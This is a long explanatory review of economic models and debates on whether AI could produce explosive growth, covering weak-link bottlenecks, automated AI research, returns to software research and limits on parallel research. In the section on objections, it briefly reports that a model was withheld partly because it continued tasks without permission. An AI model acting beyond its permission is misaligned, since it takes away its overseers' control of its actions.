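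Some evidence supports this account. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions cut off from one another about 12,000 years ago, and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 matches their ranking by initial population. But five regions are a small sample, and the data on ancient output are very uncertain. Growth may have been nearly flat until the Industrial Revolution and then jumped once. Curves fitted to the whole record match recent decades poorly. They imply that growth should already be about 7 percent, and one of them reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson attributes the poor match to falling birth rates, which is reasonable, though he chose that explanation after seeing the data.

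### Automating production or automating research

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models revised in September 2025, Trammell and Korinek (2023) distinguish two roles for human-level AI: producing goods and services, and carrying out research.

Automating production is enough to raise growth sharply in almost all the standard models, because machines can then build more machines, as in the example of the AI workers. If technology also improves at a steady rate, the number of copies each machine builds in a year keeps rising. The machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for people, as long as firms can keep replacing workers with them without the remaining work becoming a bottleneck. AI doesn't have to become dramatically cheaper either. If machines can do all work at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

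Automating research alone raises growth much less in the basic model. Firms could run as many AI researchers as they could afford, but they would have to pay for them out of output that still needed human workers. With Bloom's estimate, the long-run growth rate of technology rises from a third to half of the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

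Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers. That computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Research on chips and AI software also seems to have much higher returns than research in general, so the feedback inside AI research (covered in a later section) might be strong enough to cause a burst of explosive growth without automated factories.

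The national accounts so far show no sign of explosive growth. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether an economy is approaching it. On US data, five pointed away from explosive growth, and two pointed towards it, but with trends so slow that it would arrive around 2100. Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 do not change the conclusion. They add that growth led by automated research would give very little warning, so the absence of signs is better evidence against a gradual boom than against a sudden one.

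Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) is a numerical version of the argument. It combines a model of how computing power and better algorithms improve AI, a rule for which tasks AI can then automate, and a growth model in which investors choose how much to spend on chips, research and other capital. GATE calculates when AI will be able to do all work, whereas the examples above assume that it can. Trammell and Korinek group GATE with models that predict nearly complete automation of research within several years and rapid growth afterwards, and they note that the calibrations are partly speculative. The dates depend on how much computing AI needs before it can do every task, which nobody has measured, so they are much less reliable than the model's account of how investment and automation reinforce each other.

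### Objections and replies

Erdil and Besiroglu go through nine objections and rate how likely each one is to prevent explosive growth once AI can replace workers. They rate five as "unlikely", which they define as 10 to 33 percent, and four as "very unlikely", or 1 to 10 percent.

Governments could restrict the training of large models, or ban AI from hospitals and courtrooms. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to be only partly effective, like nuclear arms control, because countries would have so much money and military power to gain from AI. They also expect training to become cheaper, so more people could do it secretly. They cite as a precedent Britain's attempts from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its textile machines and skilled workers at home, which smugglers defeated. That is a poor comparison, since Britain was trying to stop only foreigners from using the machines.

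Benjamin Jones points out that most people live in countries that produce a twentieth to a fifth as much per person as the richest ones, even though the technology already exists. Bad government can evidently hold back growth for a very long time. Airlines, pilots and others whose assets or skills would become worthless would also lobby against the change. Davidson answers that one country without such obstacles would be enough. It might be, but a country with 1 percent of world output that grew by 30 percent a year, while the rest grew by 3 percent, would need about 20 years to reach half of world output.

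Land, energy and raw materials could also run short. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even if output needed built-up land in fixed proportion, it could grow about 67-fold, enough for about 16 years of 30 percent growth. Trammell and Korinek instead estimate the effect of scarcity from the share of income that goes to natural resources, which is less than 5 percent. If that share stayed at 5 percent and machines did all the work, long-run growth would be 20 times the growth rate of TFP, compared with 1.5 times today. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would then produce growth of 20 percent. The share might not stay that low, though, because energy is hard to replace at short notice and its price could soar in a boom.

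Time may be a harder constraint to overcome than land. Benjamin Jones observes that a larger fleet of self-driving cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and might slow them down. Faster travel would require new inventions, which require experiments. An AI physicist that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build one. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that delays of a few years in adding AI workers lower growth only slightly, but their calculation covers slow investment, not slow experiments.

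Davidson replied to Jones that growth could be enormous without new inventions. Some people already spend $1 million a year, while average world income is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to $1 million would multiply output by 100, and doing it in 18 years would take growth of 30 percent a year. This is not very convincing, because people who spend $1 million a year spend much of it on large houses, good locations and other people's time. Davidson's better example is that AI could give everyone excellent medical, legal and business advice, which requires little construction. But as a service becomes plentiful, its price falls and its share of GDP shrinks, as US farming's did from about half to a couple of percent. Davidson expects large gains before that happens. Jones and Tonetti's model of slow tasks, covered in a later section, addresses how large those gains could be.

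Slow automation could also keep growth below 30 percent a year. If replacing all human work raised output 10,000-fold, growth would average 30 percent a year over 35 years, but only 12 percent over 80. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation. They also expect most of the growth to come near the end, when AI takes over the last tasks holding everything else back. If the total gain were only 100-fold, growth over 35 years would average 14 percent, so their reply depends on a very large total gain as well as a quick transition.

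AI systems might also be too unreliable to work without supervision. Even without a law against it, firms wouldn't want to use AI that ignored their instructions. As a small example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it went on with tasks without permission. Erdil and Besiroglu treat supervision as work that stays with people. Suppose supervision and other human-only tasks account for a quarter of the economy, and that more of anything else can't easily make up for a shortage of them. Even with unlimited AI doing the rest, output would rise only eightfold. Growth would still be 30 percent a year if that rise took eight years, but 15 percent if it took fifteen. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a share of a quarter pessimistic.

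The remaining objections are that official statistics might miss the growth, that people might insist on human-made goods and services, that research might be harder than it looks, that earlier technologies such as electricity didn't speed up growth, and that physics sets limits. Erdil and Besiroglu rate the first "unlikely" and the other four "very unlikely".

The nine ratings support explosive growth less strongly together than they seem to one at a time. If the objections are independent, the midpoints of the ranges imply about a 24 percent chance that none of them prevents explosive growth, and the full ranges imply anywhere from 9 to 57 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher probability because they expect the objections to be correlated. For example, if millions of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they will find ways around most bottlenecks. This is plausible, but much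 of their optimism then depends on a judgment about how powerful intelligence is.

### The stated probabilities

| Source | Condition | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, main text | None | More than 10% |
| Davidson, plain-language summary | None | About 25% |
| Davidson, appendix | None | About 30% |
| Davidson, appendix | AI able to replace workers arrives in time | About 60% |
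| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI able to do nearly all tasks arrives this century | "About as likely as not" (33–66%) |

Davidson explains his figures in the appendix. He estimated a 45 percent chance that, by 2080, AI could do any remote job as well as a top human worker, and assumed that robots would soon follow. Given such AI, he put the chance that the economy would tend towards explosive growth at 80 percent, and the chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would stop it at 75 percent, for a combined 60 percent. He put the chance of explosive growth without such AI at 2 percent, so the overall figure is 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02, or 28 percent, which he reports as about 30. He says he did very little research on bottlenecks, which Benjamin Jones thinks matter most.

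People have already confused probabilities that assume sufficiently advanced AI with those that don't. Erdil and Besiroglu report Davidson's 30 percent probability as conditional on such AI, but his conditional figure is 60 percent. Their own introduction gives about even odds to "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" this century, which includes the chance that the AI never arrives. Their conclusion gives the same odds assuming that it does, and they say they don't make the case for the unconditional view. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a short summary of the paper, puts the odds at perhaps slightly better than even. Erdil and Besiroglu also say that anyone who puts the conditional probability below 20 percent is being unreasonable. Benjamin Jones declined to give a number, but his "very unlikely" sounds lower than 20 percent.

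Davidson's overall figure depends heavily on the 45 percent, which he took mostly from forecasts of AI made in 2020 or earlier. Someone who now thinks such AI is 90 percent likely by 2080 would get 54 percent for explosive growth without changing any of the economic assumptions.

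## Jones and Tonetti: growth limited by the tasks that stay slow

Growth of 30 percent a year requires AI to take over nearly all work, because the tasks left to people could otherwise limit growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti try to measure how strong this limit is. They estimate how much automation has added to US growth since 1950, then use the same model to project future growth. They call their estimates preliminary, and the numbers have changed a lot between drafts.

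Charles Jones explains how slowly improving tasks limit growth in the companion essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call such a necessary, slowly improving task a weak link. The theory is also named after the O-rings, the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, because better engines could not have made up for a bad seal.

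### What free software would be worth

The model treats output as a bundle of tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the economy shifts towards a task that gets cheaper. If σ is one half and a task's relative price falls by 10 percent, people use about 5 percent more of it, so they spend less on it in total. Output is:

output = (sum of weight × amount^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

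At σ = ½ this simplifies to:

1 ÷ output = sum of (weight ÷ amount)

Set the amount of every task to 1 and let each weight equal the task's share of income. The weights add up to 1, so output is 1. Now suppose AI supplies unlimited software, which has a weight of 0.02. Its term falls to zero, the sum falls to 0.98, and output rises to 1/0.98, or 1.02. Unlimited free software makes the economy 2 percent richer. In general, making tasks with income share s free multiplies output by 1/(1−s) at σ = ½, and at other elasticities by:

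(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Cognitive work is a much larger share, though economists disagree about how large. Jones and Tonetti use a third of GDP, which is half of all pay. If the share is 37 percent, output rises by a factor of 1/0.63, or about 60 percent. Spread over ten years, that gain would add 4.7 percentage points a year to growth, and then the boost would end.

| Elasticity σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (33%) | Cognitive work (37%) | Cognitive work (50%) |
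|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates in his essay that replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19 percent. The top right-hand figure matches that result.

All these figures hold the amount of every other task fixed, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s). With cognitive work at 37 percent and σ at one half, the economy would become 2.5 times as large instead of 1.6 times. The real gain is probably somewhere in between, because a tax lawyer who loses her job can't immediately start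 work as an electrician.

The difference grows as AI takes over more work. Erdil and Besiroglu's eightfold gain for an economy in which people still do a quarter of the work matches the version in which workers move, with σ = ⅓. If workers didn't move, the gain would be only twofold. Jones and Tonetti's simulations let workers move, so these one-off examples are more pessimistic than the model they introduce.

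### Evidence on the elasticity

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are almost always below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a review with an average of 0.3, and two newer studies that found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat such figures as upper limits for σ because firms also hand whole tasks over to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

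Spending on computers also suggests that σ is below one. The share of US business income that goes to information technology rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly. If σ were above one, falling computer prices should have raised that share.

Both kinds of evidence come from conditions very unlike those the formula describes. The estimates reflect firms' responses to limited changes in wages and prices, at a time when computers couldn't do most human tasks. The evidence supports an elasticity below one for past automation, but it is less informative about the effect of unlimited cognitive work.

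Jones and Tonetti have also changed the number, from 0.5 in their January slides to 0.3 in March. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical reply from July, gives 0.2 for the version it discusses. Lowering the number from 0.5 to 0.2 by itself cuts the gain from free software from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

### How much growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use official data on US private business from 1950 to 2023 and on agriculture from 1950 to 2021. They also study four industries from 1987 to 2017. No statistical office records how many tasks machines have taken over, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in successive decades. For private business, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975,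 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. The justification is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find it easy to do what people find hard, such as playing chess, and hard to do what people find easy, such as walking. Together with the data, this lets them split up the growth of total factor productivity (TFP):

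TFP growth = people's improvement and other sources + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

For private business, the sum is roughly −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.2 percent a year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. People barely improved at a given task, which is plausible because the official data count better education separately. A graduate without a computer probably writes essays little better now than in 1950.

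The share of this growth due to automation depends on what counts as automation. Moving a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker barely does. Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Tractors, for example, would have become much better, but clerks would still have added up every bill by hand. In that case, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth.

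| Sector | TFP growth per year | Remaining tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost without new automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
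| Software and publishing | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. For private business, the share is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if σ is 0.5. The higher figure would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation.

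The ChatGPT estimates are a bigger worry. If automation ran at half the estimated speed, machines' lead over people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the argument would fail. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Ideas also get harder to find, roughly as Bloom and colleagues estimated. People improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

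Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. In "Continuing the Past", machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in private business. In "Moore's Law Everywhere", they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. In the March draft, machines improve faster than people by 3.6 percentage points a year in the slow case and 9.5 in the fast one. The results below come from Jones's slides of May 2026.

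| Case | Year | Growth in income per person | Income compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the Past | 2050 | 2.3% | 1.04 times |
| Continuing the Past | 2075 | 2.6% | 1.15 times |
| Continuing the Past | 2100 | 3.0% | 1.38 times |
| Moore's Law Everywhere | 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| Moore's Law Everywhere | 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |

The March draft gives 2060 as the year the gain reaches 13 percent in the slow case, but the growth rates in the same draft don't produce that gain until about 2075.

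In the fast case, income in 2050 is 23.5 times as high as it would be with steady 2 percent growth. If the curve continued, growth would pass 30 percent a year in the late 2040s, so this model also produces explosive growth, though later than readers of Davidson or of Erdil and Besiroglu might expect. The 2050 multiple was 7.4 in the late March draft, and about a month of revisions more than tripled it.

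The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent a year, a rate the US economy has not sustained since then. If the fast case is only now beginning, every date should be about six years later, which puts 13 percent growth in 2046.

Long-run growth depends on whether people keep any essential tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the baseline, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the slow case, these three paths are almost indistinguishable in GDP figures for the next 75 years.

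In the baseline, the outcome turns on the strength of the feedback. Suppose the economy becomes 1 percent larger. The extra research and machines it can pay for eventually raise income per person by Φ percent. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth is bigger than the last and growth explodes. In the March draft Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. Below 1, growth settles at:

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

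With a population growing 1 percent a year, growth in the slow case therefore approaches 19 percent a year, though it takes a very long time to get close. If Φ were 0.90, it would approach 9 percent. The January draft put Φ at 1.40, which implies a growth explosion, but by the paper's rough formula the explosion would take 178 years. The model's prediction for the very long run is thus sensitive to Φ, while its prediction of slow change over the next few decades in the slow case has held across the revisions.

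In his essay, Jones adds that weak links could make harm arrive faster than benefits. AI that is superhuman at software can't make everyone rich until other tasks catch up, but a criminal who used it to bring down the financial system would need to break only one link.

### If automation speeds up

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes much of their disagreement to how seriously each group takes weak links. Coey was responding to Jones and Tonetti's January draft, in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040. Jones and Tonetti have since published a case with 13 percent growth in 2040, so the dispute is now largely about which speed applies.

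The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and thinks even the fast case is too slow. The main evidence offered is that AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, a change that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would barely capture. Bayesian Investor also cites a graph from the evaluation group METR, which shows very fast growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. But METR's tasks are largely software work, and Bayesian Investor simply claims that the pattern will carry over to physical work.

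The model can show how much faster automation would have to be. As long as capital's share of income stays steady, income per person grows at roughly:

people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

With people improving at 0.5 percent a year and σ at 0.3, growth of 30 percent requires machines to take over about 21 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, about twelve times the historical rate. Whether this is plausible depends as much on adoption as on what the machines can do. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race run by DARPA, a US defence agency. But AI that could do nearly all work would by definition break with the history of automation, so twelve times the old rate would not be absurd.

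In other models, too, growth can explode despite weak links. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that this can happen if automation advances fast enough.

### If firms reorganise around the slow tasks

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, though the way of doing each one can change. Farmers, for example, have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They model new methods as better machines or better workers.

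Firms can also redesign work so that they need less of a slow task. Dockers used to load cargo piece by piece, until shipping containers removed most of that job. If AI made everything else nearly free, firms would have a huge incentive to do the same with whatever work people still did. In the model this amounts to a higher σ, which greatly increases the one-off gains. With cognitive work at 37 percent of income, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 turns a gain of 22 percent into a fourfold increase.

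The simulations of the slow case are less sensitive to σ. In the January draft, output with σ at 0.5 is 4 percent above trend after 20 years and 19 percent above after 40, which is still slow. Jones and Tonetti refit the model to the same history each time they change σ, so every version has to reproduce decades of roughly 2 percent growth. A higher σ therefore does little on its own, and would matter most alongside much faster automation. If σ reached one, there would be no weak links left, and making any single task free would make output unlimited. That is a good reason to doubt that σ is that high for the whole economy.

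### If robots do the physical work

Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people seem likely to keep for decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth requires. The blog argues that robots' software can already learn about as well as people, and that robots now mostly need ordinary hardware engineering, computing power and data. It also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once no weak link involves human labour.

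The model agrees with that last step. If machines do every task, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and growth is:

machines' improvement + share of output invested × (output ÷ capital) − wear

In the March draft's fast case, machines improve by about 10 percent a year. The economy invests 20 percent of output and capital is worth 2.5 years of output, so investment adds 8 percent to capital each year, while 5 percent wears out. Growth would start at about 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 percent. As the economy gets richer, it funds more research, machines improve faster, and by a rough calculation growth passes 30 percent about five years later. With the slow case's rate of machine improvement, growth would start at about 7 percent and take around 13 years to reach 30 percent. Bayesian Investor's forecast for 2040 therefore follows from the model if robots can do everything by 2030 and machines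 improve as fast as computers have.

People might keep doing some tasks because customers want a person to do them. Bayesian Investor replies that industry can expand without such tasks. That may be true, but GDP includes them. If people spent most of their income on human carers and teachers, measured growth could be slow even while robots built factories very quickly.

Land, energy and raw materials could also become weak links, as Bayesian Investor accepts for energy. Jones and Tonetti's model includes none of these, so it can't produce this limit. Under the weak-link formula, if natural resources earn 5 percent of income, their supply never grows, and everything else becomes free, output could rise only 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 20-fold at σ = 0.5. Energy supply can grow enormously, so the real ceiling is probably much higher, but how fast it rises would depend on how quickly robots could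 build mines and power plants.

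## Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek: growth when AI research is automated

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth speeds up because a richer economy pays for more research, and research improves machines. AI companies could have a much shorter loop, because the machines they improve can do the research on the next machines. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out how strong that loop must be for growth to sustain itself. They call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, whereas Davidson's 2021 threshold was 30 percent a year. An economy whose growth rose from 2.0 to 2.1 to 2.2 percent, and so on without end, would meet the 2026 definition long before its growth reached 30 percent.

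### When AI does the research

Start with one field of research. The standard model is:

growth rate of technology = constant × research effort ÷ technology^d

The number d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If d is 1, technology that is twice as good takes twice the effort to keep improving at the same rate.

Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated d for several fields in a 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had then. Transistor counts doubled roughly 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so d is about 0.2 for chips. For the US economy as a whole, d is about 3.1, so research effort has to grow about three times as fast as total factor productivity (TFP) to keep TFP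 growing at a steady rate.

Now suppose AI takes over all the research in a field, using a fixed number of chips. When the technology gets twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to technology, so:

growth rate of technology = constant × technology^(1 − d)

Growth accelerates if d is less than 1. Writers on AI usually state this condition as r being above 1, where r is the number of times technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. In this simple version, r is 1 ÷ d.

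The economy-wide estimate of r is only 0.32, which is far too low to pass this test. Doubling the number of chips would double the number of AI researchers, who would eventually make technology 25 percent better. That would give 25 percent more researchers, who would add another 7 percent, and so on. The total gain would level off at about 39 percent, roughly one and a half times the first-round gain. If r were 1.2, the first round would multiply technology by 2.3, the second by 2.7 and the third by 3.3.

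### Adding the other sectors

If AI did all research and returns to research matched the US average, this loop alone would therefore not produce explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues add two more channels. In the first, advances in one research sector speed up another, since better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two channels outweighs diminishing returns.

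A condition of this kind has a compact mathematical form. For every pair of sectors, write down the percentage by which technology in one eventually rises when technology in the other rises by 1 percent, including the research that extra output pays for. Arrange the numbers in a table, F. Growth explodes if:

largest eigenvalue of F > 1

The eigenvalue is the factor by which an improvement grows each time its effects go around the whole network. No single sector has to pass the test on its own.

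A small network with software, chips and everything else shows how this works. Assume that AI researchers in all three sectors run on the same software and chips, and that the economy spends a fixed share of output on chips. Let a be the share of each sector's research that AI does. The condition then becomes a sum:

a ÷ d (software) + a ÷ d (chips) + 1.5 × a ÷ d (everything else) > 1

The factor of 1.5 converts a rise in TFP into a rise in output, as in Aghion and Bunel's estimate, and the extra output buys more chips. With Bloom's figures and 5 percent automation, chips contribute 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25 and everything else contributes 0.02, so fully automated software research needs returns of only about 0.73 instead of 1. Modest automation of chip design matters a lot because returns there have been so high. But chips take years to design and manufacture, so that part of the loop is slow.

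Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in the other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

The calculation above assumes that AI can keep substituting for scarce human work in the other sectors. If research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, unlimited AI on 5 percent of the tasks would raise a sector's research effort by at most 11 percent, since 1 ÷ 0.95² = 1.11. The chip loop would stall unless AI kept taking over more tasks. This fits the paper's finding that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

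### What "singularity" means here

In a model like this, a singularity is a date at which technology becomes infinite. For a single automated sector, the wait is:

years to singularity = 1 ÷ (starting growth rate × (1 − 1/r))

The growth rate here is continuously compounded, so software that becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year has a rate of 0.92. The waiting times below assume that research has just become fully automated and that nothing else slows growth.

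| Returns r | Software starts at 2.5× a year | Software starts at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 17 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.2 | 6.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.5 | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.9 | 2.3 years | 0.9 years |

Progress in the model is only twice as fast halfway to the date when technology becomes infinite as it was at the start, and ten times as fast after 90 percent of the wait. No real technology becomes infinite, so the model must have stopped being true by that date. The "within six years" result reflects a strong feedback loop in the simulation, but it is a poor guide to what the world would look like in year six.

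Small changes in r move the date by years. The date also depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent, every wait in the table doubles, even if r is the same. Historical data on r can't be used to estimate the amount of duplication, because they give only the ratio between duplication and difficulty.

A singularity in software would also not by itself produce a singularity in GDP. Charles Jones calculates that unlimited free software would make the economy about 2 percent richer. GDP would rise much further only if software sped up research and production elsewhere, which is why the 5 percent matters.

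### How strong the returns are in software

Davidson and Daniel Eth made the argument for software alone in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with estimates of r from 1 to 4. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects other estimates and adds a new one.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
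| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (second estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the number of researchers at leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Tadepalli divides the logarithms of these factors to get his figure, 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. If returns were about 6 percent lower, there would be no explosion.

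The 0.92 is very uncertain because it pools four sources that disagree by a factor of about thirteen. The lowest comes from a study that retrained old AI models with and without particular innovations, and found that most of the gains appeared only when models got bigger. Only 0.09 a year was independent of scale, which would make r about 0.1. AI companies also used far more computing power each year, as well as more staff, so crediting researchers with all the progress overstates r.

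Tadepalli's main contribution is a second condition. In the simple model, enough mediocre AI researchers can replace any brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students could outperform a researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, and splits AI progress into efficiency (how much work a chip does on tasks AI can already do) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). Both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks left to people hold back progress if only efficiency improves, and a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks if only capability does.

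The condition for capability uses the same expression as Jones and Tonetti's model, the automation rate ÷ (1 − σ). Tadepalli estimates it from METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete, which have doubled in length about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and assumes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

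Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. The more useful result is that uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

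### Research in parallel

All these models assume that progress can be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If a million engineers joined a robot factory today, it wouldn't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, and several of these steps must happen in order.

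Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort people or machines can use at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly but still outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth explodes later. If it rises just fast enough to offset that difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

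If r = 1.5, d is about 0.67. Each time software doubles in efficiency, the number of AI researchers also doubles. For growth to keep accelerating, the number who can usefully work at the same time must rise by more than 59 percent with each doubling (2^0.67 = 1.59), and nobody has measured whether it does.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies need no training and can share code and experiment logs directly, which could produce a large one-time jump in the ceiling. But they also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins would have. To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

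The proposal is good, and it would cost little compared with what AI companies spend on research. Until someone runs it, r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in this model.

### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate how well researchers can make up for a shortage of it. In some of their estimates researchers largely can, and in others they hardly can at all. The answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. But researchers can already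 learn something about large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a way to see how much a bottleneck like this could matter. (This is the economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 study.) Estimates for hundreds of scientific fields suggest that, in the median field, research tasks have an elasticity of substitution of about one half. If AI makes some tasks unlimited and free, the most that research can speed up is then:

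1 ÷ (share of research spending on the remaining tasks)²

About two-thirds of research spending goes on people. If unlimited AI took over a quarter of the human tasks, and all the equipment became unlimited too, research would go four times as fast. If it took over 90 percent, research would go 225 times as fast. But if half of the equipment budget went on things AI couldn't improve, such as laboratories and particle colliders, that speedup would fall from 225 times to 18 times.

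In AI research, the equipment is mostly computing power. Suppose experiments take up half of a company's research spending. Even if AI did everything else instantly and for free, research could be at most four times as fast. Better methods would raise that ceiling by letting researchers learn the same things from smaller experiments, so whether growth explodes would depend on how quickly those methods improved.

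A large training run can also take three months or more, which allows only about four generations of models a year if each run has to wait for the last. Companies can partly get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much a model can be improved this way.

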